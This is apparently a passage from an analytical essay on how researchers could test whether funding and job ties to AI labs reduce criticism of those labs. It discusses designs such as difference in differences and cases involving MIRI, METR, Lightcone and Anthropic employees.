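Even if selection explains the whole gap, funders can lower the field's overall rate of criticism by helping cooperative groups grow. Suppose a cooperative group and a confrontational group each comment on 20 events a year. The cooperative group criticizes a lab in 6 of its comments and the confrontational group in 16, so 22 of the 40 comments are critical, or 55%. If grants then let the cooperative group comment on 60 events at the same rate of criticism, the total rises to 34 critical comments out of 80, but the critical share falls to 42.5%. If the confrontational group later closes for lack of money, the share falls to 30%.

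Whether the public is worse off depends on which figure matters more. A legislator who wants to know if anyone has found fault with a lab benefits from the 12 extra criticisms, but one who judges expert opinion from a few articles will think experts have become more content with the labs.

Habryka makes a claim of this kind about Good Ventures in the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He argues that Moskovitz grew more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He says a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts concede that the episode is one-sided. If he is right, outspoken groups, including those that never mentioned a lab, would have lost more funding than quiet ones.

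### The same group before and after a change of funding

Researchers can follow one group through a change in its funding, as Bertrand and colleagues did with corporate grants. This shows the effect of funding only if nothing else changed the group's criticism at the same time and the group did not adjust its tone in advance. To account for news that affects every group, researchers can also track similar groups whose funding stayed the same.

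A funder's exit seems a better test than a new grant, because grantees rarely choose to lose money, but the funder may have left because of what the group was saying. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka leads, runs LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million for it over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for its work outside LessWrong. Good Ventures later stopped funding Lightcone altogether. Habryka revealed Anthropic's secret severance terms in mid-2024, and a researcher might infer that losing the funder freed him to criticize. However, Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, attributes the exit to worries about Moskovitz's reputation. If a donor leaves because a group's outspokenness has made it controversial, a before-and-after comparison gets the causation backward.

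The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 would make a cleaner test. FTX had bought $500 million of Anthropic's shares, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had made grants to AI safety groups. Those grantees lost a funder with a large stake in a lab for reasons unrelated to anything they had written about labs. Because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which gave everyone more to say about AI companies, a researcher could compare how much criticism rose among the grantees and among groups with other funders. No one seems to have done this. The comparison would still assume that losing the money affected grantees' speech only by removing the tie. That is doubtful, because some of them were also short of staff and embarrassed by their connection to a fraud.

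### Larger and smaller ties

If ties reduce criticism, a group that gets 60% of its income from one donor should withhold more criticism than a group that gets 5%. This comparison needs no untied groups, which helps because most professional organizations in the field have some tie. It assumes that donors don't give their largest grants to groups that were already the mildest, and that researchers measure the size of a tie in the right units.

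A donor's share of a group's budget is probably a better measure than the dollar amount. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI were $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021, which MIRI (2020) put at about 60% of its expected budget. The same amount would be a fifth of what Epoch AI now receives each year from Coefficient Giving. But the effect may not grow steadily with the share. A director who would have to dismiss staff after losing 20% of the budget may be as careful as one who would lose 60%. A comparison of the two would then show no difference, even if both were holding back criticism.

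Access to models has no obvious unit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found. METR later saw much more of the labs' internal information and published blunt reviews of Anthropic's reports. Its published criticism grew with its access, the opposite of what the muting hypothesis predicts. But the terms of that access had also improved, and an evaluator that sees more finds more to criticize. Barnes adds in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several labs gave METR free access for its general research as well as for evaluations, so an index of access would have to include the research access METR could lose.

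### The same person in a different job

People keep many of their beliefs when they change jobs, so comparing what someone says before and after a move can show the employer's influence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Ali, 2026). He also thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Days later Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team at Anthropic, called for more transparency and independent safeguards, according to *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

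Both cases look like people speaking freely once they no longer worked for a lab, but we can conclude that only if their beliefs stayed the same, and people who resign in protest have often recently changed their minds. People also tend to join a lab when they think well of it and leave when they don't, so their criticism would fall when they joined and rise when they left even if the job had no effect on what they said.

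Not everyone waited until they had left a lab to criticize it. Evan Hubinger, who ran Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem. The first statement was probably not very risky for him, since many people at the labs talk openly about extinction, but the second criticized his own employer.

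People who change jobs for reasons unrelated to their views would give better evidence, such as those who follow a spouse to another city or lose their jobs when a lab closes their team. Timing also helps, because a change of views is a less likely explanation for criticism that jumps in the week someone leaves than for criticism that had been building for a year. Even this evidence could miss some of the criticism that lab ties suppress, because people who leave may still hold shares or be bound by confidentiality agreements.

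### Criticism of one lab compared with another

Comparing how groups treat two labs, when they have a tie to only one, can help separate the effect of the tie from that of a cooperative temperament. Such a temperament should make a group mild about both labs. The invented figures below show how often groups criticize each lab when it does something open to criticism.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic minus OpenAI |
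|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with ties to Anthropic or its investors | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Untied groups | 65% | 55% | −10 points |

Tied groups criticize Anthropic 35 points less often than untied groups do. But they are also 25 points milder about OpenAI, to which they have no tie, so most of the gap may reflect their general temperament. Untied groups go easier on Anthropic too, by 10 points, perhaps because it behaves better. The estimate of the tie's effect is what remains:

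(20 − 40) − (55 − 65) = −10 percentage points

Economists call this a difference in differences. Here it assumes that without their ties, the tied groups would have favored Anthropic over OpenAI by the same 10 points as the untied groups. That is a strong assumption, because the method corrects for a group's mildness toward labs in general but not for its opinion of a particular lab. A group whose staff sincerely trust Anthropic is more likely to accept money from its investors, and that trust would produce the same result as muting.

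The estimate would also be wrong if the tie changed what groups wrote about OpenAI. If loyalty to Anthropic made them 5 points harsher about OpenAI, the tie would have reduced criticism of Anthropic by only 5 points, and the other 5 points of the estimate would come from the extra criticism of OpenAI. If dependence on Anthropic's investors instead made a group wary of criticizing any lab, lowering its rate by another 15 points for each, the true effect on criticism of Anthropic would be 25 points, but the method would still give 10.

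The estimated effect also depends on whether we compare criticism rates by difference or by ratio. Untied groups criticize Anthropic about 85% as often as OpenAI (55/65). If we assume that tied groups would otherwise have the same ratio, we would expect them to criticize Anthropic 34% of the time, and the estimated effect would be 14 points instead of 10.

If groups with ties to OpenAI and groups with ties to Anthropic each criticize their own lab less than the other, the difference can't come only from one lab behaving better. The OpenAI Foundation's new grants may soon make this comparison possible. A researcher could record how recipients treat both labs before the money arrives, which would also show whether they already preferred OpenAI.

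There may be too few groups for a clear answer, however. Suppose the last column of the table has a standard deviation of 20 points across groups. An effect of 10 points is then half a standard deviation, and by the usual rule of thumb a study would need about 64 groups on each side to detect it reliably.

### MIRI with and without Moskovitz's money

MIRI is a good subject for a before-and-after comparison because its funding from Moskovitz started, ran out and later resumed, and its public record predates the first grant.

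| Period | Money from Moskovitz, directly or through Open Philanthropy | What MIRI did in public |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | None yet | Welcomed the founding of OpenAI |
| 2016–2021 | Most of four grants worth $14.6 million | Mainly technical research, with bleak public writing by late 2021 |
| 2023–2025 | Earlier grants had run their course | Campaigned for a worldwide halt to frontier AI |
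| 2026 | $10 million | Launched daily commentary; its president condemned Anthropic |

Agreement does not explain why Open Philanthropy funded MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it made the first grant, of $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It then gave $3.75 million in 2017, $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. The last grant covered two years. In May 2024, well after that grant had run out, MIRI (2024) announced that its goal was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

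In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained its decision to speak out by writing that technical research was going too slowly to prevent disaster, that GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that the public and politicians had been surprisingly willing to listen. The update doesn't mention funders. A researcher with only the grant dates might conclude that losing its main funder had freed MIRI to speak, and an organization might not admit that money had influenced it, but the dates of earlier events support MIRI's account. According to its end-of-year review (MIRI, 2024), it began to scale back its research in late 2020. Open Philanthropy was then covering more than half of its budget. By late 2021, before the grant period ended, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was calling the situation "incredibly grim".

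The early grants are also a poor test of whether ties to a lab reduce criticism of it. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in May 2021, a year after the last of these grants, so he had no stake in the company to protect when they were made. Open Philanthropy had backed OpenAI, though, which might have made criticizing that lab awkward.

MIRI's statements about OpenAI suggest that a group can soften its views without receiving money from a lab's backers. In *OpenAI and other news* (2015), MIRI welcomed the new lab, expressed optimism about its research and looked forward to working with it. In November 2021 the post's writer added a correction, saying they had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015 and had written only from the optimism. MIRI had not yet received a grant from Open Philanthropy when the post appeared, but it hoped to collaborate with OpenAI. The writer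 doesn't say whether that hope affected the wording. The correction came while the 2020 grant was still running, so that grant didn't prevent it.

The 2026 gift is a better test, because Moskovitz was by then an early investor in Anthropic. In late 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, and MIRI (2025) said it didn't know how many past funders would support its public advocacy. It raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz then gave $10 million in early 2026. This was more than the roughly $7.1 million MIRI had expected to spend in 2025.

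MIRI kept speaking out. In June, its *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel that publishes news and commentary seven days a week. Around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut in November, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". MIRI's largest recent donor had invested in Anthropic, and Soares criticized the company while investors were deciding what it was worth.

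This is good evidence that the gift did not silence MIRI, but it doesn't show that other grantees are equally free. Moskovitz gave the money after Soares and Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book about the dangers of superintelligence, so he must have known what he was funding. MIRI could hardly have softened its message without abandoning its purpose. A donor also has less influence after giving a large sum than when a grant needs renewing every year. This gift and other recent donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

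Other events make it hard to measure any change in how much MIRI criticized Anthropic. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February and sold shares to the public in November, both of which would have drawn criticism anyway. AI StopWatch also covers subjects such as jobs, robots and privacy, which would lower the critical share of MIRI's output. A proper count would compare MIRI's statements about Anthropic with those about OpenAI before and after the gift, and do the same for a group whose funding had not changed.

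Some other signatories had funders with links to Anthropic. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. The institute published its own condemnation, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), on November 18. Geoffrey Irving signed as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. His signature may be better evidence than Soares's, because few people would have noticed if the head of a technical research organization had said nothing about a share offering. But the list doesn't show who declined to sign. A researcher could turn the statement into a rough test by listing the leaders of tied and untied safety groups, finding out which were invited to sign, and comparing the proportions who did.
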